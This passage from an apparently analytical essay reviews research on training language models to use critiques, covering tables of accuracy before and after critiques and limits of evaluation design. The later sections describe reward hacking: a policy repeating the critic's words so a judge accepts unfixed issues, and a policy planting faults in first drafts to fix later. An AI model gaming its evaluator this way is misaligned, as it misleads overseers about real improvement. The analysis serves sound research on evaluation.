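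About 70% of that last gain comes from AMC 2023, where the score rose from 45% to 62.5%. The published scores for this benchmark differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests it has 40 questions. The rise would then be seven more correct answers.

Critique-GRPO also did badly when another group tried it. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, it lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 34.1% to 31.9%, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 45.4%. The models and settings differed from the original, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does show that success with one set-up is weak evidence of success with another.

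One CriticOPD experiment resembles the no-critique half of the before-and-after test. A student trained with CriticOPD and one trained with ordinary distillation continued the same partial solutions to problems outside the training set. The initial student had written these solutions, 150 of which had ended in a wrong answer and 150 in a right one. The two trained students did about equally well when they started from scratch or from the partial solutions that had ended in a right answer. When they started from those that had ended in a wrong answer, the CriticOPD student succeeded 2.3 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.0 to 3.6). The effect is small, but it suggests that the CriticOPD student learned to recover from mistakes even when it isn't told about them.

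### Using a critique when it is present

Song and colleagues also report accuracy after a critique, which gives some evidence of how well the trained policies use critiques. The table shows three of their tasks. Knights and Knaves is a logic puzzle about who is lying, and MATH-500 is a set of competition problems. The last column is calculated from their results, on the assumption that no right answer became wrong.

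| Task and training | First answer right | Right after the critique | Gain | Share of wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, untrained | 5.8% | 11.9% | 6.1 points | 6% |
| Knights and Knaves, multi-turn GRPO | 35.2% | 63.6% | 28.4 points | 44% |
| Knights and Knaves, self-distillation | 80.2% | 89.6% | 9.4 points | 47% |
| Shortest Path, untrained | 3.4% | 3.4% | 0 points | 0% |
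| Shortest Path, multi-turn GRPO | 38.4% | 83.6% | 45.2 points | 73% |
| Shortest Path, self-distillation | 83.0% | 89.2% | 6.2 points | 36% |
| MATH-500, untrained | 37.6% | 58.3% | 20.7 points | 33% |
| MATH-500, multi-turn GRPO | 52.3% | 69.2% | 16.9 points | 35% |
| MATH-500, self-distillation | 54.8% | 72.5% | 17.7 points | 39% |

Results on the two puzzles are the best evidence in these papers that training can teach a policy to use critiques. Ordinary GRPO, which involves no critiques, reached 37.3% and 38.5% on first answers, about the same as multi-turn GRPO. But after a critique, the multi-turn policy corrected a large share of its wrong answers, while the untrained policy corrected few or none. The multi-turn policy had apparently learned something that helped only when a critique was present. With self-distillation, much of the improvement came in the first answer, which left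 less for the critique to add.

On MATH-500, the results resemble the invented example. Multi-turn GRPO raises accuracy after a critique by 11 points, but the gain from the critique is four points smaller, and the policy corrects only a slightly larger share of its wrong answers. The untrained policy could already use critiques of its mathematics, and training changed that ability only a little.

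Even the puzzle results don't fully test whether training taught the policy to use critiques. Song and colleagues compare answers after a critique with first answers, not with second attempts made without a critique. Each policy also revised its own drafts, so the critiques differed between policies. The same critic provided feedback in training and testing, and it sometimes revealed the solution. For the grid puzzle, it listed every square on the path, so the policy may mainly have learned to convert a list of squares into directions. In one mathematics example, the critic corrected the final addition and gave the right total.

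A policy may also be able to use critiques before it has trained on any. Zhang and colleagues took a Qwen2.5-7B that had gone through ordinary reinforcement learning and selected the 29% of training questions on which it failed all four attempts. Given step-by-step critiques, the model answered 55% of these questions correctly. It answered only 7% correctly when told just that it was wrong, and the same share when also given the correct final answer. An evaluator who tested the model only after critique training might credit the training with an ability the model already had.

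CriticOPD came closest to the right set of conditions. It cut each of 161 wrong solutions after its last error and had the student continue it eight times with the critique, eight times with a generic hint that there was an error, and eight times with neither. However, the student had trained only with ordinary distillation, and the paper's text doesn't give the three success rates. Repeating the experiment with a student trained with CriticOPD would show whether that training had changed its response to a critique.

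The three papers' main results score the final answer or, for the writing tasks, the overall quality of the text, so they don't directly measure whether the policy addressed the critic's issues. A correct answer doesn't show that the policy did what the critic asked. In one of Song and colleagues' Knights and Knaves examples, the critic tells the policy to stop assuming that one character is honest and to test the possibilities with a truth table. The revised solution drops the assumption and mentions truth tables, but it never works through one and gives the right answer without deriving it. A judge of addressed issues would probably count the first point as resolved and the second as unresolved, while the accuracy score counts only the correct answer.

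### When the judge's label is the reward

Multi-turn GRPO, self-distillation and Critique-GRPO reward correct answers or quality scores, while CriticOPD trains a student to match its teacher's choice of words. For tasks without a correct answer, a researcher could instead reward the policy whenever a judge marks an issue as addressed. Training would then favour any revision the judge accepts, including those that don't fix the issue.

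In an invented example, a policy resolves 60% of issues both before and after training, and the judge recognises 95% of the real fixes each time. Before training, the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the failures. During training, the policy learns to repeat the critic's words, and the judge then accepts 40% of the failures. The observed addressed rate rises from 61% to 73%, although the policy fixes no more issues than before.

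Correcting the new rate with the judge's old error rates would give 74%, which is even less accurate. The evaluator needs new human labels for the trained policy's revisions.

*AppliedScientist* involved no training, but the same reviewer guided the revisions and scored them. Its scores rose by 1.16 points on average, while those from Stanford Reviewer, an outside system whose comments the agent never saw, rose by 0.65. The agent may have partly fitted the papers to its own reviewer, which would explain the gap, but the two reviewers may also use their scales differently. Both figures are inflated because they count only each paper's best revision. For example, one paper started at 5 and then scored 3, 6, 4, 5 and 5, which counts as an improvement of one point.

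If the policy writes the drafts too, rewarding the addressed rate could also encourage it to leave obvious faults in its first draft and fix them once the critic points them out. Training only on drafts from another source removes this incentive, as does rewarding the quality of the final text.
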